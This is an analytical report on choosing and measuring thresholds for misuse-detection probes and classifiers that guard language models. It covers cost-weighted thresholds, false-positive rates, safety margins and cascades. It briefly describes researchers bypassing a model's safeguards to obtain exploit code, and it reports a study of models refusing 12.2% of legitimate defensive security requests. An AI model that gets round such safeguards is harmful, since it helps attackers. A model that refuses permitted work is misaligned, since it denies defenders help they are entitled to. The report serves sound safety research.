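If only the base rate changes, the developer can put the new value into the correction formula and keep the same threshold, since the false-positive rate stays the same. Other changes alter the scores of legitimate requests, so the threshold no longer gives the false-positive rate the developer chose.

A new version of the language model can do this because it produces different activations. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or thresholds. In the worst case, a switch from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Updates mostly between instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the updates a chatbot company makes, were less disruptive. The false-positive rate at least doubled in two of these nine updates. In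 another, it fell by about 95%, and recall dropped from 74% to 37%.

AUROC, a common quality check, would not have revealed these shifts in the probe's scores. It measures the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it never changed by more than 0.006 because the updates moved harmful and harmless scores together. Shire and Kim set a new threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model, which required no new labels.

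Sometimes an update also damages the probe's ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases after quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. A new threshold can't repair the ranking, but Duan did so by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones. Duan also recommends checking probes after every fine-tuning. The probe still needs a new threshold after the mapping. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of the mapping, the false-positive rate at the old threshold often remained far from its target.

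A new product brings different requests even if the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues prepared for this by training their probes on traffic from one Google product and choosing thresholds on traffic from another. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on an AI agent that might follow instructions planted in its input. Thresholds meant to raise false alarms on 10% of tasks raised them on 18.7% to 20% of new tasks.

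The mix of users also affects the false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to two collections of real users' prompts. Their linear probes flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts in one and 15% to 26% in the other. Chance may explain a little of the increase, because they set each threshold on only 200 prompts, and automatic labelling may have let some harmful prompts into the second collection. When they set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead, the false-positive rate fell to 5% or less, but average recall, the share of attacks caught, also fell, from 95% to 71% on one model and from 77% to 40% on another.

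## Choosing the threshold by weighing the two kinds of error

With a well-calibrated score, a developer knows roughly how likely a request is to be harmful, but still has to decide how likely it must be before the system acts. The textbook method is to estimate how much harm each kind of error does and minimise the total. Teams at Anthropic and Google used simpler rules in their published research. Anthropic's team fixed the share of ordinary conversations that a classifier may flag, and Google's minimised a weighted average of error rates. These rules also trade false positives against missed attacks at some rate, even if nobody states it.

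### Expected cost

Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of flagging a legitimate request and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a harmful one. Suppose that a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful. If the system acts, it makes an error only when the request is legitimate, so the expected cost is $(1-p)C_{FP}$. If it does nothing, the expected cost is $pC_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

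If a miss and a false positive are equally harmful, the system should act when the probability of misuse is above 50%. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the threshold should be about 4.8%, and if it is 10,000 times as harmful, 0.01%.

The rule comes from Elkan (2001). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* points out that it can be rational to act on a possibility that is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment loses the bank its 2% profit and annoys the customer, and Elkan prices the annoyance at $20. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, while approving one loses the full amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $2,000 payment if it is above 3%. In the same way, it should take less suspicion to act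 on a request for help with a dangerous pathogen than on a request for help with a nuisance program.

$C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ are both differences in harm between acting and not acting. If a legitimate user is flagged and gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, $C_{FP}$ is only what the user loses from the weaker answer. If an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, $C_{FN}$ is small because letting the request through does little extra harm.

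Nobody knows $C_{FN}$, the cost of a missed harmful request, to within a factor of ten. Most harmful requests that get through probably lead to nothing, while a few might contribute to a disaster. Suppose that a false flag wastes a dollar's worth of a user's time, and that one missed request in 10,000 leads to a billion dollars of damage. A miss then costs $100,000 on average, and the threshold should be 0.001%. If only one missed request in ten million does that much damage, a miss costs $100 on average and the threshold should be about 1%. These figures are invented, but both versions seem defensible, and their thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand.

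*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on detecting documents that attackers plant for a language model to retrieve, treats the ratio between the penalties for the two kinds of error as a "governance input". Whoever is responsible for the system has to choose this ratio, since the data don't contain it. The paper's examples use ratios from 1 to 20. It also assigns a penalty to sending a document for further review, because otherwise the policy with the lowest total penalty could be to review everything.

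The cost formula also needs real probabilities. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula for alerts in security operations centres, but only after calibration. For a misuse probe, raw scores and real probabilities differ greatly. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a 0.01% chance of harm corresponds to a score of about 0.91 on a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A developer who set the cutoff at a score of 0.0001, without correcting for how rare harmful requests are, might flag a large part of all traffic.

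### A fixed budget for flags

A developer can avoid estimating how harmful each kind of error is by deciding how many false alarms ordinary users should put up with. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers at Anthropic, they set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat. To do this, a developer scores many ordinary conversations and places the threshold so that one in a thousand scores above it. The developer needs no harmful examples or estimate of the base rate to set the threshold. The method also makes classifiers easy to compare, because the best one misses the fewest attacks at that flag rate.

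The budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a missed attack is than a false flag. Suppose again that ten requests in a million are harmful and that recall is 90%. A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false flags for nine attacks caught, or 111 for each. Acting on those flags is better than ignoring them only if a missed attack does more than 111 times as much harm as a false flag. If only one request in a million is harmful, the ratio has to exceed 1,100. The budget is 0.1% in both cases, and it stays at 0.1% when the company releases a model that could do far more damage, unless someone changes it.

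Kramár and colleagues at Google found another drawback of hard limits on the false-positive rate. They sometimes scored their probes this way, but stopped because the results jumped at the limit, which was too confusing. With a limit of 0.1%, a probe that flags 0.09% of ordinary prompts passes and one that flags 0.11% fails, although hardly any user would notice the difference.

A false-positive limit for ordinary chat doesn't restrict how often the classifier flags specialists. This is why Anthropic's probe could meet the limit and still do worse than the external classifiers on benign science. Even for ordinary users, the limit is only approximate, because live traffic differs from WildChat.

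Developers can also fix recall first and accept whatever false-positive rate results. Cunningham and colleagues did this for the first stage of a two-stage system, choosing a threshold at which it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Such a high rate was tolerable only because a first-stage flag led to another check rather than a refusal.

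### Google's weighted errors

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i E_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$E_i(\tau)$ is the error rate on the $i$-th set of test prompts at threshold $\tau$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on hard negatives, which are legitimate security requests that resemble attacks.

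At first sight, these weights treat a false positive on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. But they apply to rates, and there are vastly more ordinary requests than attacks. Suppose that the developer lowers the threshold a little, so that the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic rises by $\Delta f$ and recall rises by $\Delta r$. The weighted average improves if $5\,\Delta r > 50\,\Delta f$. In $N$ live requests, the change catches $\pi N \Delta r$ more attacks and adds $(1-\pi)N\Delta f$ false flags. At the point where the developer is indifferent, the number of false flags accepted for each extra attack caught is

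$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{w_{FN}}{w_{FP}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With one harmful request in 100,000, this is $\frac{5}{50} \times 99{,}999$, or about 10,000. Under these weights, a missed attack counts as much as roughly 10,000 false positives, so it is rational to act on a 0.01% chance of harm.

The implied ratio depends on the base rate:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Implied cost of a miss, in false positives | Probability above which to act |
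|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.001% |

In every row, the system acts when a request is about ten times as likely to be harmful as the average request. A developer who uses fixed weights therefore requires equally strong evidence no matter how rare misuse is. Under the expected-cost rule, if the harm assigned to each error stays fixed, the evidence must be ten times as strong when misuse is ten times rarer. Someone who adopts Google's weights for a service with much less misuse would unintentionally assign much more harm to each missed attack.

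The researchers didn't derive the weights from costs. In their Appendix K they explain that they first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that the probes missed far too many, and raised the weight to 5. At one harmful request in 100,000, this moved the implied cost of a miss from about 2,000 false positives to about 10,000. The results for the type of probe they selected show what the change did:

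| | Weight 1 on missed attacks | Weight 5 on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short benign security prompts flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Benign security conversations with several turns flagged | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

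The columns may differ in more than the threshold. The team trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the version with the lowest weighted error, so it may have kept different versions under the two weightings.

On these figures, the higher weight adds about 4,900 false flags per million ordinary requests and catches about eight more short attacks in every hundred. If ten requests in a million are attacks, that is about 6,000 extra false flags for each extra attack caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on $C_{FN}$, but someone responsible for the product could answer that question, and asking it is much more useful than asking them whether the weight should be 1 or 5.

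### How much errors on security users count

In Google's weighting, a rise in the false-positive rate on hard negatives counts 1/25 as much as the same rise on ordinary traffic. Kramár and colleagues reason that attacks are very rare (they write "true negatives", evidently a slip), so the probe should almost never flag an ordinary prompt. They also consider it acceptable to flag a hard negative occasionally.

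The reasoning is easier to defend for the service as a whole than for the people affected. If security work is 2% of legitimate traffic, as in the earlier example, raising its false-positive rate by one percentage point produces 200 extra false flags per million legitimate requests. The same rise for all other legitimate traffic produces 9,800, or 49 times as many. A developer who cared equally about every false flag would use a ratio of 49 to 1, so a ratio of 25 to 1 is more generous to security users than that. It stops being generous once security work exceeds about 4% of legitimate traffic, which it might on a platform for professional developers.

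The traffic shares are irrelevant to a security professional. If errors are independent, increasing the false positive rate from 2.0% to 6.7% raises the chance of at least one false flag in ten prompts from 18% to 50%.

The weight of 2 also appears to have played no part in choosing the threshold. The paper lists hard negatives in the training and test data, but not in the validation data the team used to set thresholds. If that list is complete, the weight affected only the score the researchers used to compare finished probes. The 6.7% would then be a side effect of balancing errors on attacks against errors on ordinary prompts. A developer who wants to limit the burden on security users has to include their requests in the data used to set the threshold.

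The false positive rates of 6.7% and 11.5% are also rough. Nearly all the rates in the paper's results are consistent with test sets of 149 benign security prompts and 61 benign conversations, which would mean that the selected probe flagged ten of the prompts and seven of the conversations. The 95% intervals would then be about 4% to 12% for the prompts and 6% to 22% for the conversations.

In an early automated search for better probe designs, the team tried another set of weights, with 200 for ordinary false positives, 6.7 for false positives on cybersecurity prompts and 4 for missed attacks. False positives on cybersecurity prompts weighed more than missed attacks in that search, but less than half as much as missed attacks in the final metric. The two sets of weights aren't strictly comparable, because the search minimised the worst weighted error instead of the average. Still, the change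 suggests that the value placed on a security professional's time was unsettled even within one project.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic has explained its choice of threshold for its Fable models in words and diagrams, without giving weights or error rates. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that are likely benign, which make up the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so in terms of the cost formula, Anthropic acts even when the probability of harm is low.

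The July post on Fable 5's safeguards, in which Anthropic classes penetration testing as high-risk dual use, sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
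| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow, though the margin may catch some |

The categories reflect the balance between the harm of misuse and the harm of blocking legitimate work more than the user's likely intent. Anthropic prohibits activities that mostly help attackers, are overtly criminal or could do very great harm, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, even though it accepts that this work is routine for professionals. The margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth.

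Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5 scored far higher on tests of skills such as exploit development than Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answers Fable 5's blocked requests. A missed request could therefore give an attacker much more help than before, which raises $C_{FN}$ and lowers the probability at which it makes sense to act.

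The wide margin also let Anthropic release the model sooner. At launch the model also blocked almost all biology queries, and Anthropic wrote in its August post on biology safeguards that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the classifiers improved. People with no interest in biology or security therefore got the model earlier, while people interested in those subjects had more of their queries blocked. The successor, Fable 5.1, still has a wider margin because of its greater cyber capabilities, and Anthropic reports that its safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

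An episode in June 2026 shows that a company may also weigh consequences other than the harm an attacker could do. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic checked, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. According to Anthropic, the bypass had only reached routine defensive work that the safeguards normally block as a safety margin. But the US government had already applied export controls after learning of the report, and Anthropic had suspended the model for all users. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Accepting these extra false positives probably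 helped get the model back on the market, though on Anthropic's own evidence it kept very little from attackers.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

Widening or narrowing a margin by moving the threshold always makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common, or at best leaves one unchanged. A better classifier can reduce both. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds with the same weights, the selected probe flagged fewer ordinary prompts than the simplest linear probe, missed fewer short attacks, and flagged 6.7% of benign security prompts instead of 11.4%. (It did slightly worse on benign conversations with several turns.)

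Anthropic's researchers achieved something similar by changing what the classifier reads. Their implementation of an older design checked the user's request and the model's answer separately. It refused 0.073% of live traffic, and people paid to attack it found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. A new classifier that read the answer together with the request refused 0.038%, and testers found two weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. The rate of weaknesses found fell by about half, but with so few discoveries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The new classifier needed about 50% more computing.

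Developers still have to decide who benefits from a better classifier. If they hold the flag rate at 0.1%, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their comparisons, the classifier catches more attacks but ordinary users see no fewer false flags. If they hold recall fixed, users see fewer false flags but the classifier catches no more attacks. Under the expected-cost rule, the split between these two benefits depends on how the classifier improved.

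Companies can also change the rules on which they train the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to exempt benign uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The company also checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish miss rates from before and after the change, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from distinguishing requests better and how much from a more permissive boundary.

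### How wide the margin should be

The best argument for a wide margin is how bad the worst outcome could be. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. If one missed request in a very large number might contribute to an epidemic, $C_{FN}$ is enormous, and it is reasonable to block many requests that are almost certainly innocent. The argument is weaker for everyday cybercrime, where one missed request usually does limited damage.

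A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a probe gives a plain attack a score of 5, before the sigmoid, and a jailbreak lowers this to 2. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 would catch the disguised attack, but would also flag every legitimate request that scores between 1 and 3. Consistent with this, Google found that raising the weight on missed attacks caught about 8 more plain short attacks in every hundred, and 27 more in every hundred of those rewritten as stories. The probe still missed many of the stories, so a lower threshold can't replace a classifier that recognises the disguise.

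Attackers can also learn where the boundary is by trying different requests. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a statement from Anthropic about a separate set of Fable 5 safeguards, which cover the development of advanced language models. Anthropic first hid these safeguards from users, reasoning that people can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be more robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It later called this the wrong trade-off and made the safeguards visible. If its original reasoning about probing is right, being honest with users about when the system has flagged them causes some of the false positives that legitimate users face.

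The main objection to a wide margin in cybersecurity is that it may hurt defenders more than attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means configuring a system to resist attack, and 34.3% for malware analysis. The models refused more often when requests mentioned authorisation or the competition (21.8%, against 11.6% for the rest). The researchers argue that attackers avoid refusals by using models without safeguards, while defenders who work within an organisation's rules can't.

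The study measured refusals by three older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, rather than flags from probes. It also detected refusals by matching phrases in the answers, so some of the 12.2% may be ordinary advice to consult an expert. It is therefore poor evidence of how often a current probe stops a defender. But its argument about who is harmed doesn't depend on those rates, and it directly affects where the threshold should be. If a missed attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a false flag, the system should act when the probability of an attack reaches 0.01%. If one false flag in 10,000 also stops a defender from preventing an equally bad attack, the expected harm of a false flag doubles, and the threshold rises to 0.02%. If one in 100 has that effect, the threshold rises to about 1%.

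The case for a wide margin therefore depends largely on what attackers can get from other models. If a model can do things that no other available model can, attackers can't switch, and a wide margin withholds something valuable from them. Anthropic gives this reason for blocking the discovery of flaws that other models would miss. When other models could find the same flaws, Anthropic argues that letting Fable 5 find and fix them is beneficial, because defenders gain more from knowing about a flaw than attackers do. Yet its low-risk category consists partly of this kind of work, and it blocks a large fraction of that category. The justification must be that the classifier can't yet reliably distinguish these requests from more dangerous ones, or that the margin stops jailbreaks. Either may well be true, but Anthropic hasn't published how many low-risk requests it blocks or how many attacks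 the margin has caught, so outsiders can't judge whether the margin is the right width.

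## Measuring a very low false-positive rate

Any rule for setting a threshold needs an estimate of how often the probe flags legitimate requests. When that rate is well below 1%, most test sets are too small to measure it, and the most common measure of a probe's quality hardly depends on the false-positive rate.

### Why a high AUROC can hide poor recall

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots a probe's recall against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. False-positive rates from 0 to 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so the probe's recall there can change the area by at most 0.001. Yet a company that blocks requests outright probably has to keep its false-positive rate in that range.

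In an invented example, probe A recognises 90% of attacks by signs that no legitimate request shares, and gives the other 10% the same scores as legitimate requests. Probe B detects only whether a request is about computer security. All attacks are, but so is 4% of legitimate traffic, and B can't distinguish those legitimate requests from attacks. At a false-positive rate of $f$, A's recall is $0.9 + 0.1f$. B's recall is $f/0.04$ until $f$ reaches 4%, and 100% after that.

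| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 90% | 2.5% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 90% | 25% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 90.5% | 100% |

B has the higher AUROC, but it cannot distinguish an attacker from a penetration tester. At an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 2.5% of attacks and 2.5% of legitimate security work.

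Real probes show similar gaps. McKenzie and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations. The best language model they compared it with caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false positives directly affect users. In Gao's tests on AI agents, one probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed planted instructions.

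AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions. Gao took another probe, which predicts whether a model will refuse a request, and trained it to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result was exploratory, and a version trained for rates below 5% did worse than the original.

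It is therefore better to choose a false-positive rate that users could tolerate and report recall at that rate. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) makes this point for high-stakes uses and reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Developers should also report the false-positive rate they measured on new data, because it can differ from their target. In one example from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a threshold set to flag 10% of harmless examples flagged 1.3% of new harmless ones and caught 54% of the harmful ones. Reporting that 54% as recall at a 10% false-positive rate would understate the detector's performance.

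Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is also only as reliable as the harmless examples used to set the threshold. One of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets has 86 conversations, half of them low-stakes. One per cent of 43 is less than one, so a 1% limit allows no false positives, and the threshold depends entirely on the highest-scoring low-stakes conversation.

### How many harmless requests a test needs

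Suppose that a developer tests $n$ independent legitimate requests and the probe flags none of them. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of this is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%, the developer needs about 6,000 legitimate requests with no flags. Gao uses the same formula to decide whether a data set is large enough to set a threshold. A 5% limit requires 59 independent harmless cases. One of the tests had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it.

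A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the allowed maximum, would still fail such a test about 45% of the time by flagging at least one of the 6,000 requests.

Estimating the rate takes far more data than putting a limit on it. The usual 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}$. For a margin of no more than a fifth of the rate itself, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-f)}{0.2^2\,f} \approx \frac{96}{f}$$

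In other words, the test has to produce roughly 96 false positives, however rare they are.

| False-positive rate | Requests needed, with no flags, to show the rate is lower | Requests needed to estimate it within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 9,500 |
| 6.7% | 44 | 1,300 |

These numbers assume that requests are independent, but requests from the same person usually aren't. In the earlier example, 1% of users have a false-positive rate of 5% and everyone else has none. If the developer collects 190,000 requests by taking 50 from each of 3,800 people, only about 38 of those people will be among the 1% who get false positives, and the margin of error grows from 20% to about 37%. Taking one request from each of 190,000 people would keep it at 20%.

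### How certain Google's figures for security work are

By these standards, the hard negatives that Kramár and colleagues used to represent legitimate security work are two very small samples. Appendix B of their paper lists the sizes of most test sets but not these two, so the 149 prompts and 61 conversations mentioned earlier are inferred from the published percentages. For instance, different classifiers flagged 4.70%, 6.71% and 14.09% of the prompts, which match 7, 10 and 21 out of 149. The inference isn't certain, because one classifier's 7.04% doesn't fit.

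If it is right, the selected probe's true rate on security prompts could be anywhere in the earlier interval of about 4% to 12%. A security request would then be about five to 17 times as likely to set off the probe as an ordinary coding request, instead of about ten times. When the team raised the weight on missed attacks, the rate rose from 2.0% to 6.7%, a difference of seven prompts, and the number of flagged conversations rose from one to seven. With the lower weight, some of the other probes flagged no conversations, but there were only 61 conversations, so the true rate could still be almost 5%.

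The paper's error bars don't capture this uncertainty. For probes, they show how much the overall error might vary if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, not how much it depends on the choice of test prompts. The interval of 4% to 12% only describes how the probe would do on more prompts like the 149 that security experts curated. A working penetration tester's requests may be quite different.

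Google could greatly improve the estimate at little expense, because about 1,300 prompts would be enough to measure a rate of 6.7% to within a fifth of its value.

### Testing on live traffic without acting

To measure the much lower false-positive rate among all users, a company can get a large enough sample from its own service. In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores live requests and records which ones it would have flagged, but doesn't act on them.

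Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's production system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system, a cascade of a probe and an external classifier, flagged 0.05% of queries. They define this rate as a share of all queries, including any real attacks, and don't mention anyone checking which queries were harmless. Anthropic nevertheless calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries in its announcement.

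The 0.05% is also an average over everyone who used the model, few of whom are biologists. If biologists sent 1% of the queries, their flag rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 5%.

A shadow deployment also can't show how people react to being blocked. A scientist who gets no answer may rephrase the question and set off the classifier again, so the flag rate might be higher once the system starts blocking requests.

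The paper gives production rates for four systems:

| System | Model it guarded | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on request and answer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

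The system with the probe flagged queries about a third more often than either of the two systems above it in the table. It also used by far the least compute, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in it than in any of the others. The probe may not be the reason for the extra flags, because the systems guarded different models and presumably ran at different times. The paper is unclear about the period measured, since the text describes a month-long run while a figure caption refers to the first week after deployment. It also doesn't give the number of queries. With a million queries per system, rates of 0.038% and 0.036% would mean 380 and 360 flags, a difference that could easily be chance.

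### Why 0.38% and 0.05% are hard to compare

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for its first classifiers in 2025, but the two figures measure different things. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) obtained the 0.38% from 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It is the increase in refusals compared with the same model without classifiers, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted at the time that the increase wasn't statistically significant, so the true increase could have been zero.

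The 0.38% is a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. If each conversation contained five queries and flags were independent, flagging 0.05% of queries would flag about 0.25% of conversations. Five is an illustrative number and real flags tend to cluster, but the difference in units alone could account for much of the apparent drop.

On the other hand, the 87% figure may understate the improvement. The classifiers behind the 0.38% covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to all four, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, and the 2026 system's improvement looks larger against that rate. (An earlier prototype, which they tuned for robustness, refused 44% of traffic.)

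The 0.073% is probably a better baseline, because Cunningham and colleagues measured it themselves on their own version of the older design, which covered all four kinds of weapon. The production system flagged 32% fewer queries than that version. Stricter thresholds probably explain part of the gap between 1.74% and 0.073%. Cunningham and colleagues set the older design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, while Sharma and colleagues had allowed false-positive rates of up to 5% on WildChat's single-turn queries.

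### Wrong labels and unrepresentative users

At such low rates, a few wrong labels can determine the result. Suppose that three of 6,000 test requests labeled harmless are really attacks. A perfect classifier will flag those three and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The developer can correct this fairly easily by having experts read the few flagged requests.

A test set that is too easy is harder to correct. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, then discarded those rated 4 to 7 and those on which it wasn't confident. This makes sense for testing whether a probe has learned a concept. But cleaning a misuse test set in the same way would probably remove many requests from virologists and penetration testers, so the measured false-positive rate would be too low for those users.

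Public chats also don't fully represent a company's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the first three systems in the table to 0.1% on WildChat (for the cascade, they calibrated the second classifier alone). The three systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic. WildChat therefore overstated the average rate, but it could still understate the rate for a drug company's research staff. Even Sharma and colleagues' live sample came only from free and Pro users of Claude.ai, so it left out companies that build the model into their own tools.

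Both Anthropic papers contain signs that scientists get more false positives than the average user. Sharma and colleagues write that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry-related queries. Cunningham and colleagues' remark about benign scientific requests, mentioned earlier, concerns the probe alone. The production system combines the probe's score with an external classifier's before refusing a request, which may reduce the difference.

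### What developers would need to publish

Outsiders need counts as well as percentages to judge the false-positive rate for one profession. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor that read only text averaged a false-positive rate of 2.7%, but the rate was 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The higher rate came from two false positives, apparently in 14 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 40%.

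A useful disclosure could be short. For example, a company might report that 400 verified virologists sent 20,000 queries in March, that the system flagged 1,300 of those queries, and that 220 of the virologists had at least one query flagged. It might add that independent experts read 300 of the flagged queries, chosen at random, and judged 294 to be legitimate work. From these invented figures, a reader could calculate that the false-positive rate was about 6.4% and that 55% of the virologists had a query flagged that month.

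The company would also have to name the model and the version of the classifier, and say whether the system was blocking requests or only recording flags. It should explain how it identified the virologists, since selecting biology questions by topic would mix their questions with students'. It should also report recall on biology attacks at the same threshold, because a classifier that flags nothing has no false positives. Publishing these details would give an attacker little help in wording a request.

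False-positive rates are easiest to measure in the professions where they are highest. Only the developer has the traffic needed to confirm a rate of 0.05% among all users, but a professional society could collect 1,300 real queries from its members and check whether the system flags 7% of them.

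## Sending flagged requests to a stronger classifier or a person

A false positive does much less damage if the flag only leads to a second check. In a design called a cascade, a company runs a probe on all traffic, passes suspicious requests to a slower and more accurate classifier, and refuses only those the classifier also flags. This allows a much lower threshold on the probe, but it helps some legitimate users far more than others.

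### Two thresholds instead of one

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested at Google, the developer sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those that score at or above the upper one. A language model with a fixed prompt classifies the requests in between, and its classification is final.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.98. A student's question about how phishing works scores 0.1 and gets an answer. A request for working ransomware scores 0.99, and the system flags it without further checks. A penetration tester's request for help scanning a client's network scores 0.7, so the system sends it to the language model for classification. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more requests to the language model, which costs more. If the two thresholds are equal, they act as an ordinary single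 threshold.

If the second check clears the tester, the tester gets the normal answer, perhaps after a short delay, and never learns that the probe's score was high. McKenzie and colleagues point out that false positives at the first stage then only use extra computing. They suggest that their probes could be useful first filters at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%. The first stage mainly needs high recall, because an attack it misses never reaches the second check.

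### Anthropic's production cascade

The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has only one threshold on the probe. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. If the score passes the threshold, an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two results:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

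Both $z$ values are scores before the sigmoid, so they can be negative. If the probe gives an exchange 3 and the classifier gives it −5, the final score is −0.6. If the probe gave it 6 instead, the final score would be 1.05. The probe can't trigger a refusal before the classifier has scored the exchange, but its score still has slightly more than half the weight in the decision. A biologist whose questions score very high on the probe could therefore be refused even though the classifier alone would have allowed them.

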